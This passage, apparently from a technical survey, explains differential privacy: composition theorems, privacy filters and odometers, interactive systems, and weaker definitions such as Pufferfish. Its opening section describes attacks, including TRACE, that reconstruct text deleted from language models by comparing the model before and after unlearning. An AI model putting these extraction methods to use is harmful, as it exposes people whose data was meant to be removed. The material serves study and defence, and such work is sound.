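A language model writes by giving a probability to each possible next word (or part of a word). If a word is much more probable under the old model than under the new one, it probably comes from a deleted passage. One version of the attack squares the old probability and divides the result by the new one. Suppose the old model gives "diabetes" a probability of 20% and "asthma" 30%, and the new model gives them 5% and 30%. "Asthma" is the more probable word under the old model, but the attack chooses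 "diabetes" because it scores 0.8 and "asthma" scores 0.3. The attack also excludes words with an extremely low probability under the old model, because otherwise the comparison can produce nonsense.

The table shows how often each method recovered the missing half of a passage in full.

| Text collection | Model | New version only | Old version only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
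| MUSE | Llama2-7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| TOFU | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| TOFU | Llama2-7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| WMDP | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| WMDP | Llama2-7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

The new version is almost useless to the attacker by itself, because the company trained it without the deleted passages. But using it alongside the old version raised the success rate by 2.5 to 12.3 percentage points. The old version's predictions reflect both the deleted passages and the rest of its training data, and the new version helps the attacker separate the two.

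The gain was smaller when the old model had trained on the text for longer and so had memorised more of it. A real attacker would also need some way to choose how heavily to weigh the difference between the models, since the best weight was not the same for Phi-1.5 and Llama2-7B. The attacker does not need a copy of either model if they can get the probabilities through an online service and have saved those from the old version.

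Retraining a large language model is expensive, so companies often use approximate unlearning, which adjusts the existing model to make the unwanted text less probable. *TRACE* (2026) presents an attack on this method that doesn't require the attacker to know any part of the text. A language model stores a list of numbers for each word in its vocabulary. In the experiments, unlearning changed these numbers for the words in the deleted passages, so the attacker could compare the models from before and after unlearning to get a short list of words. The attacker then built sentences from these words, favouring ones that scored as fluent under the old model and much less likely under the new one.

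In tests on Llama2-7B with text from MUSE, the researchers deleted eight passages at a time. Across six unlearning methods, the attack recovered 92.5% to 96.3% of the passages in full. A version that judged sentences by the old model alone recovered at most 37.5%. That version still got its list of words by comparing the two models, so an attacker with only the old model would probably do worse. When the researchers deleted 128 passages at once, the full attack still recovered about 74% under both unlearning methods they tried.

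These rates depend on how thoroughly the old model had memorised the text. With a smaller model, TinyLlama, the attack recovered 51% of the passages after four rounds of training on them and 84% after six. After five rounds, it recovered 76% when the attacker could see the models' internal numbers, but 55% when the attacker could see only their word probabilities.

Adding noise during unlearning made reconstruction harder but also made the model forget less. The attack was much less effective against exact retraining, although *TRACE* still recovered a small share of the passages. Deleting the old model from the company's servers would not help if outsiders had already downloaded it, which Wu and colleagues note is common when a company publishes a model's parameters.

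## What does differential privacy guarantee when releases are combined?

Releases that each satisfy differential privacy also satisfy it together, with a larger ε. A data holder can use a composition theorem to calculate the combined ε from the separate values, in the simplest case by adding them.

### Why the ε values add

Suppose the advertiser publishes two releases, z₁ from a mechanism with parameter ε₁ and z₂ from a mechanism with parameter ε₂, and each mechanism draws its own random noise. As before, D is the table in which Dana clicked and D′ is the one in which she did not. Because the noise is independent, the probability of getting both releases is the product of their separate probabilities, so

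P(z₁, z₂ | D) / P(z₁, z₂ | D′) = [P(z₁ | D) / P(z₁ | D′)] × [P(z₂ | D) / P(z₂ | D′)] ≤ e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂).

Each further release multiplies the bound on the ratio by another factor, so for k releases the ratio is at most e raised to the sum of their ε values. This result is called basic composition. *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan and Wang, 2021) gives a version for approximate DP in which the δ values also add up.

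This argument doesn't depend on the adversary's beliefs. Each factor compares two complete tables in which everyone else's label is fixed, so nothing the adversary learns about those labels from z₁ can weaken the limit for z₂. The DP limit holds for every possible table, including those the adversary still considers possible after seeing z₁. An average-case analysis of z₂ instead relies on the adversary's uncertainty about the other labels, which z₁ may have changed.

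For the same reason, the second question can depend on the first answer. Whatever question the adversary chooses after seeing z₁, the mechanism that answers it satisfies DP at ε₂. The second factor becomes P(z₂ | D, z₁) / P(z₂ | D′, z₁), which is still at most e^ε₂. This guarantee does not cover the mechanism that returned the whole column of labels in response to a good guess, because that mechanism does not satisfy pure DP. If a guess is right for exactly 512,500 rows, changing one of those labels brings the number of correct rows below the threshold, and an output that was certain becomes impossible.

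Noise also protects Dana when someone subtracts Monday's total from Tuesday's. If the advertiser adds Laplace noise at ε = 0.1 to each total, the noise has a standard deviation of about 14 clicks. The difference between the two noisy totals then has a standard deviation of 20, so it reveals very little about one person's label. The combined privacy loss from the two releases is at most 0.1 for Dana, who is only in Tuesday's total, and at most 0.2 for the other 99 people, who are in both.

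Each new total needs fresh noise. If the software added Monday's noise to Tuesday's total as well, subtracting one total from the other would cancel the noise and reveal Dana's exact label, even though each total separately satisfies DP at ε = 0.1. The software can still send out an unchanged release again without harm.

*Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) points out that organisations with data about the same people do not have to coordinate for this protection to hold. If the two hospitals with patients in common each publish an analysis at ε = 0.5, those patients have a guarantee at ε = 1. But someone has to know about both analyses to tell the patients that the total is 1.

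A guarantee with a very large ε gives little protection. *Why Privacy Needs Composition* points out that an employer who repeats the same question can average away the noise in the answers. With one answer a day at ε = 0.1, the total ε reaches 36.5 after a year. If the true count has not changed, the average of the 365 answers has a standard deviation of only 0.74.

### Five noisy copies of one label

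Suppose five partners ask for the click column, and the advertiser's software applies randomized response at ε = 1 independently for each of them. The partners then compare their copies. If Dana's label is equally likely to be 0 or 1, an adversary with one copy can guess it correctly 73.1% of the time. With five copies, the best guess is the value that appears in at least three of them, and it is correct 87.6% of the time.

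| Copies that match Dana's true label | Probability | Posterior for her true label |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.9% | 99.3% |
| 4 | 38.4% | 95.3% |
| 3 | 28.3% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 26.9% |
| 1 | 1.9% | 4.7% |
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.7% |

Each copy multiplies or divides the odds by e, so five matching copies multiply them by e^5, or about 148. The resulting posterior of 99.3% equals the limit for a total ε of 5, so basic composition cannot give a smaller total here.

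The advertiser can avoid this loss by flipping the labels once and sending every partner the same column. The total ε then stays at 1, however many partners there are. If each partner must have a fresh copy, the advertiser can keep the total at 1 by using ε = 0.2 for each. But a partner's estimate of the total number of clicks then has a standard error of about 5,000, compared with just under 1,000 from a copy at ε = 1.

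### Why the total can grow more slowly

Differential privacy with a total ε of 5 allows an adversary to guess a label with two equally likely values correctly up to 99.3% of the time. Guessing from the five noisy copies was correct only 87.6% of the time, because the copies seldom all match the true label. The gap between the worst case and the usual case becomes much wider with more releases.

The privacy loss of a release is the log of the likelihood ratio for the output that occurs. It is positive if the output is more likely under the true table and negative if it is more likely under the alternative. The total loss for k independent releases is the sum of their losses. Each copy of Dana's label has a loss of 1 if it matches her true label and −1 if it doesn't, so five copies can have a total loss of 5, 3, 1, −1, −3 or −5.

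Now suppose the advertiser publishes 100 copies at ε = 0.1. Basic composition bounds the total privacy loss at 10, but the loss reaches 10 only if all 100 copies match the true label, and the probability of that is about 1 in 10^28. Each copy matches 52.5% of the time, so the positive and negative losses mostly cancel. The average total loss is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1. If the label is equally likely to take either value, an adversary who sees all 100 copies guesses it correctly about 69% of the time, less often than with a single copy at ε = 1.

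Steinke shows that any mechanism with pure DP has an average privacy loss of at most ε²/2, with a variance of at most ε². Over k releases, the total loss therefore has an average of at most kε²/2 and a standard deviation of at most ε√k. The standard deviation grows with the square root of k because independent variations in the losses partly cancel.

This is the basis of advanced composition, which Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan proved in 2010. In Steinke's version, k releases with pure DP at ε together satisfy approximate DP for any δ above zero, with

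total ε = kε²/2 + ε√(2k ln(1/δ)).

The first term is the limit on the average loss. The second is a margin for losses above the average, and a smaller δ makes it larger. For 100 releases at ε = 0.1 and a δ of one in a million, the terms are 0.5 and 5.26, or about 5.8 in total. The original formula has kε(e^ε − 1) as its first term, which raises the total to about 6.3.

Advanced composition does not always give a smaller total than simple addition. With the same ε and δ, addition gives the smaller total for up to 30 releases. For the five copies at ε = 1, addition gives 5 and the advanced formula gives 14.3. Because the formula's first term grows in proportion to k, the total grows roughly with the square root of k only while kε² is small. A data holder can use whichever total is smaller.

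Steinke derives the formula with zero-concentrated DP (zCDP), a definition suited to adding up many releases. It has one parameter, ρ (rho), and requires that for every pair of tables that differ in one person's data, the privacy loss Z satisfies

E[e^(tZ)] ≤ e^(t(t+1)ρ) for every t ≥ 0.

Large losses strongly affect the average on the left, especially when t is large, so the definition limits how often they can occur. For independent releases, the average of the product is the product of the averages, so the ρ values add. Steinke proves that they also add when each release depends on earlier ones, because the limit on the second loss holds for every possible first output.

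In the 100-release example, pure DP at ε implies zCDP with ρ = ε²/2, which is 0.005 for each release. These values add up to ρ = 0.5 for all 100 releases. zCDP at ρ implies approximate DP with ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)), which for ρ = 0.5 is again about 5.8.

Rényi DP works similarly but sets a separate limit for each value of t, written as an order α = t + 1. The limits at each order add up across releases, so a data holder can keep a total for each of many orders and, at the end, convert the one that gives the smallest ε. A mechanism that satisfies zCDP with parameter ρ has a Rényi limit of αρ at every order α, so zCDP is a Rényi guarantee in which ρ alone sets all the limits.

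Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, found the smallest total that is valid for all mechanisms with given parameters. The key to the result is that randomized response is the worst case. For any two tables D and D′ that differ in one person's data, someone could reproduce the output of any mechanism with pure DP at ε by taking a single bit that indicates which table is real, applying randomized response at ε to it, and processing the result. Post-processing cannot increase the loss, so k releases reveal no more than k noisy copies of that bit. The optimal total is then the smallest ε_total for which

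Σ P(i copies match) × max{0, 1 − e^(ε_total − (2i − k)ε)} ≤ δ,

where the sum covers every i from 0 to k.

| Method | Total ε for 100 releases at ε = 0.1 | δ |
|---|---|---|
| Basic composition | 10 | 0 |
| Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan's formula | 6.3 | 10^−6 |
| zCDP with the simple conversion | 5.8 | 10^−6 |
| zCDP with a tighter conversion from Steinke | 5.2 | 10^−6 |
| Optimal composition | 4.8 | 10^−6 |

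*The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2015) finds that advanced composition gives totals about 30–40% above the optimum. When the releases have different ε values, the exact formula for the optimum has a term for every subset of the releases, which means more than 10^30 terms for 100 releases.

The optimal total is the smallest that can be guaranteed when only each mechanism's ε and δ are known. If the data holder knows the full distribution of each mechanism's privacy loss, it can combine these distributions numerically and often get a smaller total. For the cases in between, where each mechanism is known to satisfy several pairs of ε and δ at once, Cadir, Najib and Shkel (2026) derive the exact total for any number of pairs in *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints*.

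When the total ε grows more slowly, each release needs less noise. Suppose the advertiser wants to publish 10,000 counts, each of which could include Dana, at a total ε of 1 and a δ of one in a million. With basic composition, each count gets an ε of 0.0001 and needs Laplace noise with a standard deviation of about 14,000. With zCDP, Laplace noise with a standard deviation of about 760 is enough, and Gaussian noise needs only about 535 for the same ρ.

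Better accounting cannot slow the growth much further. Steinke proves that when the number of counts k is large compared with the number of people, any mechanism with approximate DP and a sufficiently small δ has an average error at least proportional to √k on some table, up to the point where the answers are useless. The error must grow because accurate answers correlate with the data of everyone in the table, and over many counts the correlation becomes strong enough to show who is in the table, which DP does not allow. The same square root appears in the reconstruction attacks on noisy counts.

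Blanc, Pires and Pitassi (2025) note in *Differential privacy from axioms* that under several average-case definitions of privacy, the total privacy loss grows in proportion to the number of releases, whereas under differential privacy it grows more slowly, even when each release depends on earlier ones.

### Releases about different people

When releases use data about different people, the total ε is the largest of the separate values rather than their sum, a rule called parallel composition. Suppose the advertiser publishes a noisy click count for each of 50 regions, each at ε = 0.1. Dana lives in only one region, so changing her label affects only one count, and the other 49 factors in the likelihood ratio equal 1. The total ε is therefore 0.1, whereas adding the 50 values would give 5.

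The groups must not depend on the secret data. Regions are safe under label DP because they are public features, which stay the same when a label changes. If Dana's region were secret too, changing it would move her from one count to another, and the total would be 0.2.

Parallel composition fails when the groups overlap. If the advertiser also publishes counts by age band and by web page, each at ε = 0.1, Dana is in one count of each kind, so the total ε for all three sets is 0.3. *SafeTab-P* (2025), which describes software for detailed demographic tables from the 2020 US census, proves a general version of this rule for zCDP. If every release has the same ρ and nobody's record is in more than z of them, the total is z × ρ, however many releases there are.

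The advertiser's monthly reports overlap almost completely. Someone who stays in the table all year is in 12 reports, so simple addition gives a total ε of 1.2 for 12 monthly totals at ε = 0.1 each. If each report covered only the people who had joined that month, the total ε for the year would be 0.1. But each count would then cover a smaller group with the same amount of noise.

Group privacy still sets the limit for people whose labels depend on one another. If Dana and her three relatives live in different regions, changing all four labels can multiply the likelihood ratio by up to e^0.4.

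### When the data holder chooses ε along the way

The advertiser may not know at the start of the year how many reports it will publish or how accurate each one must be. A disappointing result in March might lead it to use a larger ε in April. The theorems so far allow later questions to depend on earlier answers, but they require the values of ε to be fixed in advance.

Ryan Rogers and colleagues introduced two tools for this situation in *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016). A privacy filter enforces a budget set in advance and stops the releases before they can exceed it. A privacy odometer has no preset limit and gives a running total of the privacy loss, which is valid whenever someone reads it, even if they chose that moment based on the results so far.

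For pure DP, the filter adds up the ε values and blocks any release that would take the sum above the budget. The proof of basic composition still works, because the factors multiply to at most e^budget in every possible sequence of outputs. Choosing each ε along the way therefore gives the same guarantee as fixing them all in advance. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (Regehr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists Rényi DP and zCDP among the other definitions for which this is true. An advertiser with a zCDP budget of ρ = 0.5 can thus divide it up as it goes and still end with an ε of about 5.8 at a δ of one in a million.

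Henzinger, Safavi and Vadhan note in *Concurrent Composition for Differentially Private Continual Mechanisms* (2024) that the advanced composition theorem can fail if an adversary chooses the privacy parameters based on earlier outputs. According to *DDUO* (2021), the original filters for advanced composition allowed parameters to be chosen this way, but with slightly worse constants. Whitehouse and colleagues showed in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) that a filter can match the advanced composition rate, including the constants, as long as the data holder sets the privacy target in advance.

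Odometers are harder to make precise. *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity* (2025) describes how researchers built them for Rényi DP by running many filters with different limits at once. The odometer's reading is the smallest limit the releases have not yet exceeded. This reading is usually slightly too high because there are only finitely many filters.

The most accurate accounting uses the whole distribution of privacy losses, but under it the guarantee can weaken if the advertiser chooses each release after seeing the earlier ones. For example, suppose the budget is ε = 1.5 with δ = 0.211, a δ far too large for real use but chosen to keep the arithmetic short. The first release is Dana's label with randomized response at ε = 1. The second is either another randomized response at ε = 1 or a mechanism that publishes her true label with probability 0.21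 and otherwise publishes nothing. If the advertiser fixes the second release in advance, the exact δ at ε = 1.5 is 0.210 for either choice, which is within the budget.

But suppose an analyst waits for the first result, then asks for randomized response if it is a click and for the other mechanism if it is not. Consider the outcomes that point to a click, which are two published clicks or a revealed click. If Dana clicked, their combined probability is 59.1%. If she did not, it is 7.23%. The definition of DP then requires a δ of at least

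0.591 − e^1.5 × 0.0723 = 0.267,

which is over the budget, although a filter that checked only the two releases actually used would have allowed them. After a published click, a second one is enough to take the privacy loss beyond 1.5. After a published non-click, only the full disclosure can do so. The analyst gets more by matching the second mechanism to the first result than by committing to either.

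Regehr and colleagues prove that, excluding some artificial mechanisms, a filter with exact accounting is free for every possible budget only if any two permitted combinations of releases can be ranked, with one revealing at least as much as the other in every respect. Gaussian noise meets this condition, but most realistic collections of mechanisms do not, and neither do combinations of mechanisms with pure DP. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) finds that the problem also affects the main method for training machine-learning models privately, which adds Gaussian noise to calculations on random samples of the data.

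Regehr and colleagues show that there is a limit to how far the true parameters can exceed the budget. Their bound applies to up to k releases whose privacy losses have the same distribution when D and D′ are swapped, as with randomized response. It multiplies δ and ε + 1 by a factor that grows like log k. They do not know whether the factor has to grow.

They also designed a filter that avoids the problem by tracking the remaining budget. After each release, the filter replaces the remaining budget with the largest Gaussian budget that, combined with that release, does not exceed the previous budget. When each release uses only a small part of the budget, this filter allows on average about 57% more pure-DP releases than an earlier Gaussian filter, which is practically as many as if the data holder had fixed every release in advance.

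A filter could allow more releases by also using the published outputs. In *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers*, Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon (2026) consider releases that each reveal something with a small probability θ and otherwise reveal nothing. A filter that uses the outputs can continue until the first real loss, which takes about 1/θ releases on average. A filter that uses only the record of which mechanisms have run must stop after a number of releases that does not increase as θ shrinks. They prove that this difference, and the corresponding one for odometers, can be arbitrarily large. But they warn that some natural stopping rules based on the actual loss break the DP guarantee, because the outputs then determine when the releases end.

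### Several systems at once

Some mechanisms answer a long series of questions and carry secret information from one answer to the next. One is the sparse vector technique, which reports only whether each answer is above a threshold. Henzinger and colleagues point out that adding up a separate ε for each answer would defeat the technique's purpose, because its guarantee and noise do not depend on the number of questions. A data holder must therefore analyse the whole series of questions and answers as one release.

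The definition of DP for such a system has to cover every strategy an adversary might use. Henzinger and colleagues show why with an artificial example. A mechanism with a δ of one in a million first publishes a random number between one and a million, then publishes the whole dataset if the next question is that number. An adversary who wrote the questions beforehand would almost certainly not guess the number, but one who reads the first answer can submit it as the next question and get the dataset. Interactive DP therefore requires that the adversary's entire view of the conversation have nearly the same distribution for D and D′, whatever the strategy.

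Now suppose the advertiser runs two such systems on the same table. A partner who alternates between them can use an answer from one to choose the next question for the other. If the partner had to finish with one system before starting on the other, the earlier proofs would apply with little change. Interleaved questions need a separate proof because neither system's answers come from a single uninterrupted release.

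Vadhan and Wang extend the result about randomized response to interactive systems with pure DP. They prove that, for any two tables that differ in one person's data, a simulator can imitate an entire system with pure DP at ε using only one bit that has passed through randomized response at ε. The same simulator works for every strategy the adversary might use. The adversary's view of k interleaved conversations is therefore a post-processed version of k noisy bits, which the simulators could receive before the first question. So in this setting, called concurrent composition, basic, advanced and optimal composition all give the same totals as for single releases.

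Their result for approximate DP was weaker, because the total δ could be up to e^ε_total times the sum of the separate values, or 148 times the sum at a total ε of 5. Henzinger and colleagues recount how later researchers removed this factor. Lyu extended all the composition theorems for approximate DP to interleaved conversations, and Haney and colleagues did the same for filters. According to Regehr and colleagues, concurrent composition now adds no extra privacy loss for any of the common forms of DP, so any extra loss in a flexible system comes from choosing the privacy parameters along the way.

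All these results assume that the data stay the same once a system has started. But the advertiser's table gains rows every month, and an adversary who controls some of the accounts can influence those rows. Henzinger and colleagues prove that the usual totals still hold when the adversary chooses both the questions and the changes to the data. *Online Differentially Private Consistent Clustering* (2026) uses the simplest form of this theorem, in which the ε values of all the interleaved systems are summed, and so are their δ values. Filters also work in this setting, with the same guarantees as for single releases.

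Parallel composition is the exception, because although it remains valid for pure DP with changing data, Henzinger and colleagues show that it can fail for approximate DP when the number of systems is unlimited. Suppose each system has a one-in-a-million chance of announcing at the start that it will publish all the data it receives. Each system then satisfies DP with ε = 0 and a δ of one in a million. An adversary who can open a million systems has a 63% chance of seeing at least one make this announcement, and can then direct Dana's record to that system. Dana's risk depends on all the systems even though her record is in only one, so the correct theorem takes into account the product of 1 − δ over all of them.

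For pure DP, the rule for overlapping groups also applies to interleaved systems. *Node Differential Privacy via Node-Stable Graph Projections* (2026) uses a theorem from Henzinger and colleagues for cases where changing one person's data affects at most s systems. The total privacy loss is then the same as for s ordinary releases, regardless of how many systems are running.

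## Could a weaker definition than differential privacy survive reuse?

The composition theorems work because differential privacy (DP) covers every possible table, including tables that no realistic adversary would consider. Critics object to DP for the same reason. The exact result of a referendum does not satisfy DP at any ε, yet few voters worry that the published count exposes them. Desfontaines's PhD thesis, *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, describes how sceptics often respond to advocates of formal guarantees by saying that no real attacker knows everyone else's data and asking for a realistic attack.

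Several researchers have tried to turn this objection into a definition, by treating what the adversary doesn't know as a source of protection.

### Definitions that rely on the adversary's ignorance

Noiseless privacy, which Bhaskar and colleagues proposed in 2011, treats the table as a random draw from a distribution that represents the adversary's uncertainty. A release must have nearly the same distribution whether or not Dana clicked, given whatever the adversary already knows. The randomness can come entirely from other people's labels, so the mechanism may publish exact counts, which DP forbids.

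Desfontaines, Krahmer and colleagues (2019), in *Differential privacy with partial knowledge*, show how much protection this can give. Suppose 10 million people vote in a referendum and an attacker knows 99% of the votes. The other 100,000 are independent, and each has at least a 10% chance of going either way. Such a vote behaves as if the voter tossed a fair coin 20% of the time and followed some other rule the rest of the time. The total therefore contains about 20,000 coin flips, with a standard deviation of about 70 votes, and these hide an individual vote much as added noise would. In general, the exact total satisfies the definition with

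ε = √(14 ln(1/δ) / (λ(n − 1))),

where n is the number of unknown votes and λ is the smallest chance of either answer. (The formula holds for ε up to 1, as long as the result is also at least 27/(λ(n − 1)).) For the referendum, ε is about 0.15 at a δ of one in ten million. Earlier bounds for voters with different probabilities only gave a δ of around 1/√n, which is far too large.

If the adversary knows none of the million labels and everyone has at least a 3% chance of clicking, the formula gives an ε of about 0.09 at a δ of one in a hundred million for the advertiser's exact total.

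Rare behaviour leaves too little uncertainty for this to work. Desfontaines and colleagues prove that withholding counts below a threshold can still protect people in that case against a passive attacker, who knows some records but cannot change any. An active attacker may be able to defeat the threshold by adding fake records. If the system publishes only counts above 50, someone who creates 50 accounts with the rare behaviour will see a count as soon as one real person behaves the same way.

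All these guarantees cover only a single release, and a differencing attack on two exact totals still works. Bhaskar and colleagues' composition theorem avoids this attack by requiring each count to include enough new people whose data are independent of the earlier records. That requirement suits events that happen once per person, such as registering for a service, but not the advertiser's table.

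When the same people answer several yes-or-no questions, Desfontaines and colleagues suggest analysing the counts together, treating d counts as one question with 2^d possible answers. The smallest probability λ is then at most 1/2^d, which it reaches when every combination of answers is equally likely. In that best case, with a million people and a δ of one in a hundred million, the formula gives an ε of 0.02 for one count and 0.5 for ten. At twelve counts, as in a year of monthly reports, ε passes 1 and the formula no longer provides a guarantee.

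Breutigam and Reischuk prove composition bounds that don't require new data, by dividing the existing records at random. If each of the advertiser's 12 monthly reports used a different twelfth of the table, an estimate of total clicks from one part would have a standard deviation of about 570. Laplace noise at a total ε of 0.1 for all 12 reports would have a standard deviation of 170, so in this example the weaker definition would give less accurate totals than DP.

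Noiseless privacy can also count learning a fact about the population as a privacy violation. Suppose an ad is either very popular or very unpopular, and the adversary doesn't know which. A release that reveals which one is true changes the adversary's belief about Dana, so it violates the definition even if her own label hardly affected the result. An adversary who already knew the ad's popularity would learn almost nothing about her from the same release. The definition is therefore harder to satisfy against the less informed adversary.

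*Coupled-Worlds Privacy* (Bassily, Groce and colleagues, 2013) avoids this by comparing the real release with one that a simulator could produce without Dana's record. The main version of its definition, distributional differential privacy, requires the two to look similar for every data distribution in a chosen set. It permits exact sums, such as the total income of a social network's users, if people's incomes are uncertain enough. It also permits exact histograms with the small counts removed, if the adversary is unsure how many people are in the sample.

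This definition fails in a different way when records depend on each other. Desfontaines and colleagues consider a table that contains every record twice. The simulator can restore Dana's missing record from the duplicate, so a mechanism that publishes the whole table satisfies the definition with ε = 0. They fix this by comparing the real table with one in which Dana's record changes but its duplicate does not.

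Bassily and colleagues prove that the ε values of two mechanisms add up if the second mechanism remains private against an adversary who has seen the first one's output, and the first remains private against an adversary who has seen the simulated output of the second. Tuesday's exact total fails the first condition once Monday's is public. The theorem helps analyze two releases jointly, but the advertiser still has to know about both.

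Pufferfish is more flexible than DP. It limits how far a release can change the odds between chosen secrets under chosen priors. A data holder can include priors in which relatives infect one another, to limit inferences about illness that DP would permit. With other priors, it can allow exact statistics that DP forbids. But Pufferfish has no general composition theorem, and the decoy tables and parities of Bai and colleagues show how badly its protection can fail when releases are combined. Researchers have addressed this by analysing several releases jointly, or by using particular mechanisms that compose with themselves.

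A simple addition rule does not by itself make a definition safe. Farokhi's *Noiseless Privacy* (2019) proposes a definition that uses neither noise nor priors, and gives it the same name as Bhaskar and colleagues' definition. Its privacy budgets add up just as in pure DP, and it is immune to post-processing. But Bai and colleagues point out that a mechanism that satisfies it can still leak secrets.

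### What composition requires of Pufferfish

Bai and colleagues asked what must be true of a set of Pufferfish mechanisms if their ε values add up, however often the data holder runs them. Let D be a table in which Dana clicked. They prove that there must be a set of weights β₁, β₂, … on the tables D₁, D₂, … in which she did not click, such that for every mechanism M in the set and every output ω,

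P(M(D) = ω) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D₁) = ω)^β₁ × P(M(D₂) = ω)^β₂ × …

The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so the product on the right is a weighted geometric mean. The same must hold with the two secrets exchanged and for every other pair of secrets, though the weights can differ from case to case. If one table has all the weight, the condition becomes

P(M(D) = ω) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D₁) = ω),

which has the same form as pure DP. No prior appears in either inequality.

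The proof considers an adversary who sees a very large number of outputs, r. If the ε values add, these outputs can change the odds between the two secrets by a factor of at most e^(rε). With so many outputs, the prior hardly matters, and the adversary is in effect comparing the table that best fits the outputs if Dana clicked with the table that best fits them if she did not.

Bai and colleagues then look for the mix of outputs that most favours D over every table in which she did not click. If a fraction α₁ of the outputs are ω₁, a fraction α₂ are ω₂, and so on, the average evidence per run for D over a rival D′ is

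α₁ log[P(ω₁ | D) / P(ω₁ | D′)] + α₂ log[P(ω₂ | D) / P(ω₂ | D′)] + …

This is linear in the fractions, so finding the worst mix is a linear program, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints. Every linear program has a dual, a minimisation problem with the same optimal value, and the unknowns in this dual are the weights on the rival tables. If no mix of outputs can provide more than ε of evidence per run, the dual therefore has a solution whose weights satisfy the inequality for every output.

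The condition detects the collapse in the earlier example with three people. The mechanism there published either comparisons with Dana's label or the parity of the number of clicks. Suppose the labels of Dana, Bob and Carol are 1, 0, 1. Among the tables in which Dana did not click, only 0, 1, 0 could have produced the same comparisons, so it must have all the weight, or the geometric mean would include a zero. But 0, 1, 0 has a different parity, so no set of weights works for both outputs, and the condition fails for every finite ε.

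A mechanism that only publishes the parity meets the condition with ε = 0, because all the weight can go on 0, 1, 1, which has the same parity as the real table. Repeating the release reveals nothing new. Yet publishing the parity violates DP at every ε, because changing one label always changes the parity. The necessary condition is therefore weaker than ordinary DP in that the comparison table can differ from the real one in several people's labels.

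### Does post-processing leave only DP?

A guarantee of this kind should also survive post-processing. Bai and colleagues state in a second theorem that, once a data holder has removed any redundant inequalities, the rest are immune to post-processing if and only if each puts all its weight on one table. From this they conclude that composable Pufferfish mechanisms should satisfy DP-style inequalities.

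Bai and colleagues base their argument on convexity. Post-processing can merge outputs or split them at random, which amounts to taking weighted sums of their probabilities. The inequalities still hold afterwards if the permitted sets of probabilities are convex, meaning that the average of any two permitted sets is also permitted. Bai and colleagues argue that this is true only when each inequality involves a single comparison table.

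The positive half of the theorem is correct, but the negative half does not seem to hold as stated, because inequalities with several comparison tables also survive post-processing. Suppose two comparison tables have equal weight. One produces outputs A and B with probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the other with probabilities of 10% and 90%. The geometric mean is 30% for each output, so the inequality limits the combined probability of A and B under D to 0.6 × e^ε. If someone merges the two outputs, the geometric mean becomes 100% and the limit rises to e^ε, which makes the inequality easier to satisfy. Hölder's inequality shows that merging never lowers the limit, whatever the weights, and splitting an output at random scales both sides equally.

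In the example, suppose A and B each have a probability of 50% under D. The inequality with equal weights then holds at an ε of 0.51, while a comparison with either table alone requires an ε of 1.61. So post-processing does not require single-table comparisons at the same ε.

The first theorem is unaffected, and it already shows that a composable mechanism cannot rely on the prior alone to hide a secret, which was the main attraction of a posterior-based definition. Any output the mechanism can produce from the real table must also be possible from at least one table where the secret is different, and the same comparison tables must work for every mechanism in the set. Ordinary DP guarantees this by always comparing tables that differ in one person's data.

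The theorem covers only pure Pufferfish with finitely many possible datasets and outputs. The limit to finite sets matters little in practice because stored data have limited size. Bai and colleagues conjecture that a similar result holds for versions of Pufferfish with a δ.

### Converting a DP guarantee into a Pufferfish guarantee

Bai and colleagues also show how to build composable Pufferfish mechanisms from existing DP ones. The conversion depends on how far a secret's influence spreads through the data. For example, a patient with an infectious disease may be very likely to infect close family, less likely to infect friends, and unlikely to infect anyone else.

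For each number b, the data holder finds the b entries in the table that are most closely tied to the secret. It then calculates a(b), the largest amount by which the remaining entries could change the log-odds of the secret. These values form the a(b)-influence curve. If a mechanism satisfies DP at ε for changes to a single entry, it satisfies Pufferfish at

b × ε + a(b)

for any b. The first term is the usual limit for a group of b entries, and the second accounts for what the rest of the data could reveal. The data holder can use whichever b gives the smallest total.

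Suppose a long record shows, for each day, whether Dana visited a clinic, and each day's entry has a 75% chance of matching the previous day's. If the secret is a single day's entry, Bai and colleagues' formula for such chains gives the following values.

| Entries in the close group, b | a(b) | Pufferfish ε for one release at DP ε = 0.1 | Pufferfish ε for ten such releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.20 | 2.30 | 3.20 |
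| 3 | 1.02 | 1.32 | 4.02 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 7.25 |
| 11 | 0.06 | 1.16 | 11.06 |

For one release, the best choice is b = 7, which gives 0.95. Treating a whole year as one group would give 36.5. For ten releases, the best choice is b = 1, which gives 3.20. The total grows slowly because repeating a release adds to what the mechanism reveals but not to the dependence between the entries, so the data holder counts a(b) only once, however many releases there are.

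The conversion still requires a prior. If the data holder underestimates a(b) at the chosen b, the Pufferfish guarantee weakens by at most the size of that error, but the underlying DP guarantee does not change.

Bai and colleagues adapted a DP mechanism for choosing the most popular items and tested it on location check-ins from the app Foursquare. At a Pufferfish ε of 1, it correctly identified the most visited type of place in a country 88.5% of the time, compared with 46.4% for an earlier Pufferfish method based on Laplace noise. Allowing for errors of 20% in the prior's probabilities reduced the adapted mechanism's accuracy to 81.8%. At an ε of 0.5, the same allowance reduced its accuracy from 79.0% to 42.4%, so uncertainty about the prior can greatly reduce accuracy when the privacy target is strict.

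### Four axioms that lead back to DP

Blanc and colleagues ask what any reasonable definition of privacy would have to satisfy, rather than starting from a particular rival to DP. They represent a definition as a measure that gives every algorithm a number, where lower means more private, and call an algorithm private if its number is at most 1. They then propose four axioms.

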